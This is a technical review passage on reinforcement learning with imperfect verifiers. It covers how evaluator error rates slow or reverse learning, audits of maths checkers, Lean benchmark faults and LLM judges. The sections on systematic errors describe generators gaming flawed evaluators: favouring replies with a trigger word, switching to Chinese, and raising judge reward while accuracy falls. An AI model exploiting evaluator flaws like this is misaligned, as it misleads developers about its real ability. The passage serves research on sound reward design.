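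Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues for the error rates of two evaluators on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate of 10.4% and a false-acceptance rate of 0%, so its J is 1 − 0.104 − 0, or about 0.90. A language-model judge had a false-rejection rate of 16.2% and a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%, so its J is 1 − 0.162 − 0.336, or about 0.50. These calculations follow Gupta and Joshi's definitions, in which the false-rejection rate is a share of correct answers and the false-acceptance rate is a share of wrong ones. J would be different if the original figures were shares of all answers.

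These rates differ from the chance that a given verdict is mistaken, which also depends on how often the generator is right. If the generator is right half the time, about 29% of this judge's acceptances are wrong, compared with 78% if it is right 10% of the time, although J is 0.50 in both cases. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems. Its rejections were nearly always correct, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong answers, so its J is at most 0.13.

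### Deriving the speed of learning

For a single question, each of the generator's possible replies is either good or bad, and *p* is the probability of a bad reply. In the simplest version of the model, one adjustable number *z* controls *p* through *z* = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so raising *z* makes bad replies more likely. The speed of learning then follows in three steps.

1. **The push on *z*.** A policy gradient update after a bad reply moves *z* by that reply's advantage times (1 − *p*). After a good reply, it moves *z* by the advantage times −*p*. Bad replies turn up with probability *p* and good ones with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push is *p*(1 − *p*) × (average advantage of bad replies − average advantage of good replies).
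2. **The gap in advantages.** Good replies earn an average reward of 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and bad replies earn the false-acceptance rate. The difference is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap in advantages is J ÷ σ.
3. **From *z* back to *p*.** A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.

Multiplying these together, with η for the learning rate, gives:

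rate of change of *p* = −η × J × *p*²(1 − *p*)² ÷ σ

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether bad replies become more or less common. If J is above zero, bad replies eventually disappear. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the generator changes only at random. If J is below zero, bad replies eventually replace good ones.

The size of J sets the speed, but not alone, because σ also depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator accepts a share *q* of all replies, σ is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rad and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Putting the two MATH-500 evaluators into the full equation gives these speeds, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect evaluator:

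| Share of replies that are good | Rule checker, J ≈ 0.90 | Language-model judge, J ≈ 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% |

The rule of thumb holds in the middle row, but on a hard question the judge slows learning more than would be expected from J. A perfect evaluator would accept only 10% of the replies to such a question, which makes σ small and gives each success a large advantage. The judge accepts 39%, most of them wrong, which removes much of that boost. The rule checker slows learning mainly when the generator is usually right, because nearly half of the checker's rejections are then mistakes. In the model, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² (where *t* is the number of steps) if the evaluator never falsely rejects, and only in proportion to 1/*t* if it does.

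Learning speed also depends on how difficult the task is for the generator. With a perfect evaluator, learning is fastest when the generator is right half the time and about 12 times slower when it is right 5% of the time. A generator that starts at 1% correct needs almost four times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%.

At a success rate of exactly zero, the learning speed is also zero, because the algorithm can only make a good reply more likely after sampling one. A very rare solution has almost the same problem in practice. If one reply in a thousand is good, about one in 125 groups of eight replies contains a good one. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reweights the solutions a generator already has and can't reliably add new ones.

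### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that errors are random. Every bad reply must have the same chance of being accepted, regardless of its length, opening words, particular mistake or anything else about it. Likewise, every good reply must have the same chance of being rejected.

The model also treats each reply as a single choice and each question as a separate problem, so learning on one question can't help or harm another. It assumes small steps, fresh replies from the current generator, and groups large enough for averages to be reliable. Its basic form leaves out the KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect if the steps are small enough. Most of these are ordinary simplifications, but real evaluators routinely violate the first one.

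A fuller version of Rad and colleagues' model divides good and bad replies into kinds. When the evaluator accepts several kinds of good reply equally, the kind that was most common at the start grows until it replaces the others. Suppose again that the generator writes a muddled explanation three times as often as a clear one, and that the evaluator passes both. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution preserves the three-to-one ratio. In the model, which has no such penalty, the muddled explanation replaces the clear one entirely. Bad replies instead spread evenly over the different kinds of mistake, which slows their removal.

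### Ties and graded criteria

The equation describes large groups, which always contain both accepted and rejected replies to compare. Real groups are small, so all their replies may get the same verdict, which leaves nothing to compare. If the evaluator accepts a share *a* of replies, the chance of this in a group of eight is *a*⁸ + (1 − *a*)⁸. As mentioned earlier, that is under 1% at a 50% acceptance rate and about 66% at 5%.

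Partial credit can break many of these ties. For example, if a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and a reply meets each one 55% of the time, independently of the rest, it meets all five about 5% of the time. When the reward requires meeting all five, all eight replies get the same score in 66% of groups. When the reward is the number of criteria met, this happens in only about one group in 5,000. The gain will be smaller with real criteria because they are not independent. A reply that gets the drug interaction wrong, for instance, will probably fail several at once.

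Fewer ties do not always mean more learning. The language-model judge above would also break most ties. On a question where 5% of replies are right, it would accept 36% of replies and leave fewer than 3% of groups tied, but 88% of the replies it accepted would be wrong. Partial credit speeds up learning to the extent that replies with higher partial scores are closer to good ones.

### Experiments with random errors

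Rad and colleagues tested the model on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, using 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one, supplied the true verdict. The software then flipped verdicts at random at chosen rates. Before training, the generator solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting, the results were:

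| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The scores rank in the order of J, and the generator's score barely changes when J is zero. The speeds fit the equation less well. At a J of −0.1, the equation predicts that accuracy will change at less than a tenth of the speed it would under a perfect evaluator, yet the generator lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing generator wrote longer and longer replies, which the software cut off and scored as zero, adding further false rejections.

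Two settings share a J of 0.3, and the one with only false rejections did better. Rad and colleagues connect this to their 1/*t*² and 1/*t* results, but those results favour the opposite, an evaluator that never falsely rejects. A better explanation is that training was still at an early stage. Under the equation, a generator that is right 12.8% of the time learns about 2.3 times as fast with the false rejections as with the false acceptances. Allowing for groups of eight, in many of which the evaluator would reject every output, cuts this to about 1.2 times, a small advantage in the observed direction.

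**Errors shared by a whole group.** Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems. The reward was mainly the share of three unit tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, the software sometimes flipped every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem, with a new random draw each time the problem came up. A flip reverses every advantage in the group. With 30% noise, 30% of the updates push the wrong way, which leaves 40% of the signal on average (70% minus 30%).

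Averaged over two late checkpoints, the generator scored 0.890 without noise. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and 30% noise lowered it by about two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell quickly above 30% noise, with an average best score of 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%, compared with 0.900 without noise. The score at 50% is still above the 0.487 that the generator scored before training, although J is zero at that noise level. The generator could still learn from a separate penalty for replies without a proper code block, which the software never flipped.

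Flipping individual replies did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 when each reply had its own chance of a flip, and 0.854 when each test result did. J is 0.8 in all three cases. The difference probably comes from the ranking within the group. Whole-group flipping either preserves or exactly reverses the ranking, whereas a stray false acceptance puts one bad reply level with the good ones. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, though GLM4 9B, the second generator that Plesner and colleagues tried, showed a similar pattern.

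Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues' paper as a reason to care more about false acceptances than false rejections, but its current version no longer supports that advice. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates. However, they prove that swapping the rates leaves the training signal unchanged with whole-group errors and no format penalties, so their design can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

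They also ran a small check outside programming, on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after training without noise and 0.603 after training with 30% noise. This check used a different training algorithm and only one run per setting.

**The choice of generator.** Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained models with PPO while flipping the rewards for all answers to some questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theoretical model predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theoretical model predicts only slower learning.

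Qwen models may be unusually tolerant of noisy rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. An evaluator with a J of zero should produce no learning, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. The Qwen model may have improved partly because it had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, so tolerance of noise may look more general than it is.

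El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped individual verdicts and found much larger losses. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% without noise, 69.4% with 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, and 48.4% when those rates were 40% and 50%. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.7% to 59.8% and 35.0% at the same settings. On MATH, a harder test, 30% false acceptances and 40% false rejections lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by only 0.2 points but Qwen3-4B's by more than 27. Here the Qwen model was the more fragile one, so model family doesn't explain how much noise lowers scores either.

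### Why 40% noise can be tolerable or ruinous

Part of the disagreement is about what "40%" means. When the software flips 40% of verdicts in each direction, J is 0.2. With 40% false acceptances and 50% false rejections, J falls to 0.1. With 60% false acceptances and 50% false rejections, J is negative, and even a perfect training run would make the model worse.

The structure of the noise also matters. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions, as did Plesner and colleagues in their main experiment, while El Mansouri and colleagues flipped single replies. Gupta and Joshi also point to differences in the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without clipping. When they restored clipping in a short test, the score under noise rose by about six points. These differences don't explain the gap between Llama-3.2-3B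 and Qwen3-4B, since the same team trained both with the same noise.

The choice of measure can also hide a loss caused by noise. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, 40% noise lowered the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved in one attempt from 0.814 to 0.756, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts did not change.

Even an evaluator's measured J can be a poor guide to how well it trains a generator. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained generators against two real reward models after estimating the models' error rates. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. The other accepted 22% and rejected 32%, for a J of 0.46. In all three comparisons, the evaluator with the lower J produced the better generator. The gap was large with Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 64.0% with the lower-J evaluator and 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM. However,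 the error rates were estimated partly on correct answers with altered numbers, which may not resemble a generator's own mistakes.

### Whether more training closes the gap

Rad and colleagues' claim that noise affects "rate, not fate" applies in the limit of infinite training. Their runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the scores were still ranked by J, and they say they are agnostic about where the curves would end up. Every real training run has a limited budget, so slower learning means a lower score when training stops.

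*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the claim directly, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. It injects false acceptances and false rejections at controlled rates and increases computation by sampling more replies per question. The gap in accuracy persisted despite a substantial increase in computation. This is evidence that adding computation alone does not overcome noise, although sampling more replies per question is not the same as training for more steps, and the models are very small.

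El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when training includes a KL penalty, a noisy evaluator leads to a strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. The generator stops improving once the penalty for moving further from the starting model offsets the gain in reward, and noise makes that gain smaller. The size of the drop depends on the penalty's strength, β. For a generator that starts out right 25% of the time, a β of 1 in their formula gives a final accuracy of 81% with a perfect evaluator, 68% with the rule checker and 48% with the language-model judge. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, all three accuracies are above 99.9%, so a weak penalty can't explain large losses by itself.

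El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction for known error rates. In Dr. GRPO, it divides every advantage by J, which strengthens the reward without identifying any of the mistaken verdicts. This recovered much of the lost accuracy in some cases. At 20% false acceptances and 30% false rejections, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 65.9% to 70.6%. Under light noise, Llama-3.2-1B rose to 71.0%, well above its noise-free score of 65.7%. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. The noise-free run may also have had poorly chosen settings, in which case some of the accuracy loss attributed to noise has little to do with it.

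Random errors can also hurt performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which training Llama-3.2-3B under uncorrected noise cut its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 73.9% to 43.9%. A theory that models one question at a time cannot capture this effect.

### Errors that follow a pattern

An evaluator makes a systematic error when its mistakes depend on some feature of the reply. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except that it accepts anything containing the word "python", and that 1% of bad replies contain it. Its J is 0.99, so the equation predicts that learning will proceed at almost full speed. But those bad replies get full reward, so training makes them more common. Once all bad replies contain the word, the false-acceptance rate is 100% and J is zero, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

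*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, who give the scores, random errors mostly delayed learning. When the evaluator wrongly accepted replies containing "python", first-attempt accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when it wrongly accepted replies that opened with "Certainly". The generator did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

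That last result makes sense given the rewards. A generator that solves 60% of problems honestly receives an average reward of 0.6. A trigger that always works gives a reward of 1, but one that works half the time averages only 0.5, so the generator has no reason to learn it. In the experiments, the damage tracked the trigger's reward advantage over honest solving, multiplied by how often the generator produced the trigger at the start. Neither quantity appears in J, and Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts the effects of systematic errors. However, they specified the errors by hand on a simple task, and real evaluators may have several interacting faults.

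False rejections can also be systematic. When the evaluator rejected correct answers across a whole domain, accuracy plateaued. When it rejected answers in English, the generator learned to reply in Chinese. Replying in Chinese is harmless in arithmetic, but it would be of little use to a patient asking about warfarin in English.

Plesner and colleagues may have seen this effect arise naturally when they replaced the unit tests with language-model judges. The generator's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. They ran each judge only once and did not establish how the generator was earning the higher reward.

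**Wrong answers that resemble the generator's own.** Some systematic errors offer the generator nothing to exploit. Zhu and Kang (2026), also covered in the survey, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the generator had produced. The average drop in score across five maths benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. They describe noisy data as "destructive", while Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", but the two experiments tested different kinds of error. Randomly flipped verdicts don't favour any particular wrong answer, whereas a wrong reference consistently rewards one mistake, in this case one the generator was already inclined to make.

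**Naturally occurring test errors.** Most of these experiments added errors deliberately. In July 2026, Zhang published a preregistered study of naturally occurring errors. MBPP, the collection of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, has few tests per problem, and its original tests accept 15.3% of the untrained generator's programs that a more thorough set rejects. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that training on the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The share of false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps, so the generator had apparently not learned to exploit the weaknesses in the tests.

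This is only one study, and it used simple programs. A developer watching only the training reward would still have overestimated the generator's progress. Checking 16 sample programs per problem beforehand was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances.

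## Audits of how often evaluators are wrong

An audit runs an evaluator on a fixed set of outputs for which the auditor already knows the right verdicts. It needs no training run, so it takes little compute, and it can expose a fault before a generator learns to exploit it. Determining the right verdicts is the hard part. An auditor can work them out for an answer such as 1/2, but needs an expert to judge an explanation of a drug interaction.

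Gupta and Joshi conclude from audits of evaluators that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting good replies, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting bad ones. The pattern has exceptions. In one audit of programming tasks, a language model wrote new tests to close loopholes in the old ones, but about 62% of its tests were defective and rejected the correct solution.

### Answer checkers and program tests

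Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for human markers by taking 4,990 correct answers to maths problems and rewriting them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites is certainly wrong. Xin tried four configurations of widely used checkers and scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it ought to handle:

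| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Accepted, excluding synthetic answers | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | No verdict at all |
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

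The two settings of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under its setting for LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. That setting can accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it, an error that should be easy to fix. Earlier work had instead blamed checking failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

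About 2,000 of the answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in real collections. Leaving out the synthetic answers puts the cascade slightly ahead of the string normaliser, although Xin writes that it preserves the ordering of the checkers. Which checker looks best therefore depends partly on which answers the audit includes.

The cascade first checks whether the answers match exactly, then compares the numbers with a tolerance of 0.01%, then compares them algebraically. It accepted every equivalent answer that it could process. However, it also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then within the tolerance. It accepted no off-by-one answers when the correct value was smaller. The average false-acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16.0%, hides this difference.

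These figures aren't the error rates a generator would meet in training, because real replies don't contain every kind of rewrite equally often. For example, a generator that never puts a full stop after its answer isn't affected by an evaluator's errors on full stops. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) showing that rule-based checkers accepted 86–93% of correct model-written answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. Units are part of the reason, since a rule may not recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes".

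Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected replies, of which 38.5% were correct. The false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, could be much lower. If a generator is right 90% of the time and a checker catches every wrong answer, falsely rejecting 7% of the correct answers would produce about the same figure.

False rejections also cluster. In another study by Xin, failures within groups of eight replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this may only reflect the question's difficulty. Clustering makes unanimous groups more common, which give GRPO no training signal.

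Tests of programs usually err in the other direction, by passing incorrect programs. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 19–29%. The reference answers can be wrong too. Zhu and Kang used a model's supposedly wrong answers as false references in a training experiment, and found that 16.4% of those answers were right.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

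Lean's core is extremely reliable at checking proofs. The software around it is less reliable, and a bug in versions before 4.20.0 let at least three faulty proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass as valid. But a person or language model has to write the formal statement first. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman looked for errors in these statements in five widely used sets of Lean problems (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026).

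Some of the errors come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, and 2 ÷ 0 also equals 0, so a formula can look right and mean something else. Other errors are omissions. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the equality cases.

Sometimes the original question is wrong. A problem in ProverBench concerns whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. It sets *u* = *y* − 2*x* and mistakenly swaps *x* and *u* when it states that *x* + *u*√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 solve the equation and give *u* = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3.

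Automatic checks on 13 released versions of the five sets, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 warnings. This total isn't an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can trigger several warnings, and on ProverBench a language-model filter dismissed 35% of the warnings as false alarms. For 398 findings, the software certified that the statement was unprovable or empty of content. Half of these came from one fault in ProverBench, whose files declared statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

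These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates. In training, an impossible statement mostly wastes computation, but a weakened statement is worse because it rewards the generator for proving something easier than the question.

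Outside the benchmarks, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a Lean version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list, but the formal statement was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Gupta and Joshi report that, for a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of accepted answers were correct. The other 15.5% were wrong despite having a proof.

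Language models can help find mistranslations, but only as a first pass. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real.

### Gaps in knowledge graphs and fact collections

Knowledge graphs mostly record what is true, so failing to find a claim in the graph is little evidence about whether it is true. The claim may be false, true but missing, or present under another name. If an evaluator can only accept or reject, and it rejects whatever it can't find, it will wrongly reject true claims that are missing from the graph or listed under another name.

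If a graph links ibuprofen to bleeding but not to platelets, a reply that correctly explains the effect on platelets contains a claim the graph does not support. Under GRPO, that reply would score lower than one that leaves out the explanation, and training would make the true statement rarer. The same link is missing in every round, so the error is systematic.

Gaps in the graph also make longer explanations more likely to be wrongly rejected. If the graph covers 95% of the relevant facts and the gaps fall independently, a check that rejects any reply with an unsupported claim would pass a reply with three true claims 86% of the time, and one with ten true claims 60% of the time. A developer could accept unsupported claims instead, but then invented facts would also pass. Outdated entries cause both kinds of error, because the evaluator accepts the old advice and rejects its replacement.

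In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected facts by asking four language models to list the knowledge needed for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An algorithm grouped similar statements and kept one from each group, leaving about 112,000. The evaluator, a small model trained on GPT-4o's judgements, measures what share of the facts in a piece of reasoning are correct (precision) and what share of the listed facts appear in it (recall).

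When Llama-3-8B reached the right answer, its reasoning contained 87.0% of the listed facts on average, compared with 75.8% for one small version of DeepSeek-R1. An evaluator that required every listed fact would therefore reject a lot of successful reasoning, and Hwang and colleagues say that a correct answer doesn't need all of them. Precision, the share of facts in the reasoning that are correct, was still 81.1% when Llama-3-8B got the answer wrong, so checking facts alone would miss much of what went wrong.

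The small evaluator's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.3 out of 100 for judging whether a fact was accurate and 94.7 for judging whether a listed fact was present. These scores measure how well it applies the collection of facts, but not whether the collection is correct. Hwang and colleagues checked the collection and found its factual accuracy and relevance high. Still, the four models that supplied the facts scored between 84.8% and 88.7% on MMLU, and a misconception they share could have entered the collection without any of them contradicting it.

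### Language models applying written criteria

Judges' accuracy varies widely when a criterion is hard to apply. Gupta and Joshi describe RubricEval, a test of whether judges mark individual rubric items correctly. On the harder half of the disputed items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 55.65% and 84.81%, equivalent to Youden's index values of about 0.11 to 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. These items were deliberately difficult. The judges in Scale AI's training study did better on ordinary rubrics, although that study compared them with stronger models.

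*Rubrics as Rewards*, another study from Scale AI, reports that its rubric-based scoring helps smaller judges match human preferences. But a judge that has a rubric doesn't necessarily apply it to the reply. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers trained only on the text of rubrics, with no replies, could partly predict a judge's scores.

This may not be a flaw, since some criteria are easy to meet and a classifier may learn which ones. Bagaria and colleagues also found a clearer problem. When they reversed either the reply or the criterion, the judges often did not change their verdicts. Such a judge might give the criterion "advises against ibuprofen" the same mark whether the reply advises against ibuprofen or recommends it. Some judges also approve empty or irrelevant answers.

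Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges each made mistakes 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Under a standard formula for correlated votes, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. Smarter ways of combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In another study, a different method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, so the problem may be partly fixable.

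### Judges and expert writing

Shared mistakes are especially worrying when the judges share a preference. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) gave examples of language models preferring their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested this more systematically in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), using published computer science papers. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the original and the replacement in both orders and chose the better one.

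Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote and judged sections. Depending on the pairing, the judges preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 produce instructions for writing a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model-written section scored higher every time.

The rubrics made things worse because they were mostly lists of content to include. A good introduction deliberately leaves things out, but the models tended to summarize the whole paper, which satisfies more rubric items. A warfarin rubric could have the same fault if it gave points for every true fact about bleeding, because it would reward giving the patient more information than they need.

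Li and colleagues next had another model repeatedly revise the rubric-writing instructions so that human sections would score above model ones. On five papers not used in the revision, the human sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the model sections' average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics rewarded selection and economy more than coverage. Their success still depended on a capable judge. On stories and Wikipedia articles, the smallest judge tested, Qwen3.5-27B, still favoured the model's writing.

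All of this assumes that the published section is better. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but Li and colleagues report no blind comparison in which experts chose between the originals and the replacements. The revised rubrics can't settle the question either, because the process selected them for scoring human writing higher. The rubrics do have some independent support from a test in which the researchers trained a model on them and compared its sections with the untrained model's. Judging blind and on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model 16 times out of 18. The rubrics seem to capture something that these experts value, though 18 comparisons by the method's inventors is a small test.

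### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

An evaluator's error rate also depends on which model's outputs it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the solutions without access to the right answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its Youden's index is therefore at most 0.68 for the weaker generator and 0.17 for the stronger one, which it would reach only by accepting every correct solution.

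Weak models often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, which judges can detect. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a coherent argument for a wrong answer. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error. A stronger judge did not help much with strong models' errors. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the generators improved.

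According to figures Gupta and Joshi quote from this study, the judges rejected 0.6% of correct solutions on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a right answer because their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

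The older judges in this study are much weaker than today's, and the study compares different generators, not early and late versions of one. Gupta and Joshi say it is still a hypothesis that an evaluator with a reference answer would decline in the same way during training, but they cite one evaluator of reasoning steps that lost accuracy as training went on.

A fixed set of outputs also can't show which mistakes a generator will learn to make. The harm from the cascade's tolerance for off-by-one answers depends on how often the generator makes that error on large numbers. Overall accuracy is only a rough guide to training results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But xVerify, a far more accurate classifier of answers than Math-Verify,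 added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the generator's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training.

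## Training experiments with formal rule checkers

Formal checkers rarely misjudge the statements they can parse, and in training experiments they often make generators more accurate. But they have no influence over the parts of a reply they don't process, and in some experiments the generator's reasoning ended up in those parts.

### How a solver judges a reply

A developer can use a solver as an evaluator by having the generator write all or part of its explanation in a formal language. In the simplest design, software runs the formal part as a program, and the evaluator accepts the reply if the program works and its output matches a known answer.

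A solver can also test a single claim. Suppose the generator has written four statements: the patient takes warfarin, ibuprofen is an NSAID, nobody on warfarin should take an NSAID unless a doctor agrees, and no doctor has agreed. To test whether "this patient should not take ibuprofen" follows, the solver adds the opposite claim and checks whether all five statements can be true together. They can't, so the claim follows. The test is exact, but it covers only the formal statements, which may mistranslate the question.

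### Marking the faulty part of an output

RLSF, the 2024 method that turns a tool's error report into rewards for individual tokens, is an early example. Jha and colleagues tried it on five tasks. In the first, small models translated pseudo-code (a program described line by line in English) into the programming language C++. If the result didn't compile, the tokens in the lines that the compiler had flagged got a reward of 0, and all other tokens got 1. If it did compile, every token got 1 plus the share of tests that the program passed. The results for the model CodeGemma-2B were:

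| Training | Programs that compile | Tests passed | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.3% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Plus a yes/no reward | 54.9% | 24.7% | 12.8% |
| Plus RLSF | 64.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

Jha and colleagues credit the token-level marks for the improvement over the yes/no reward. However, the yes/no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the RLSF reward also rose with the number of tests passed, so the comparison changed two things at once. Training a second model with the yes/no reward raised the share of its C++ programs that compiled from 12.0% to 48.4%, but the share that passed every test fell from 10.0% to 9.2%.

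Three chemistry tasks allow a fairer comparison, because both rewards enforced the same requirements. The models wrote molecules as strings of characters, and RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, reported errors such as unclosed rings. When a report identified a character, the penalty applied to that character. When the task was to predict the product of a reaction, the reward also penalised atoms that weren't in the ingredients. When Mistral-7B generated molecules from a description, 1.1% of them matched the reference exactly after supervised fine-tuning alone, 4.0% after adding the yes/no reward and 13.6% after adding RLSF instead.

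Chemical validity was much easier to teach than the right answer. With RLSF, 99.8% of the reaction products from another model, Galactica-1.3B, were valid molecules, but only 19.8% matched the reference. (Some of the others may have been acceptable, since the researchers selected inputs with several possible outputs.)

The last task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Llama-2-7B solved 1% of 100 test games both before training and after training with a yes/no reward, but 26% after RLSF. This result fits the theory of learning speed, since an error report is informative even when every attempt fails.

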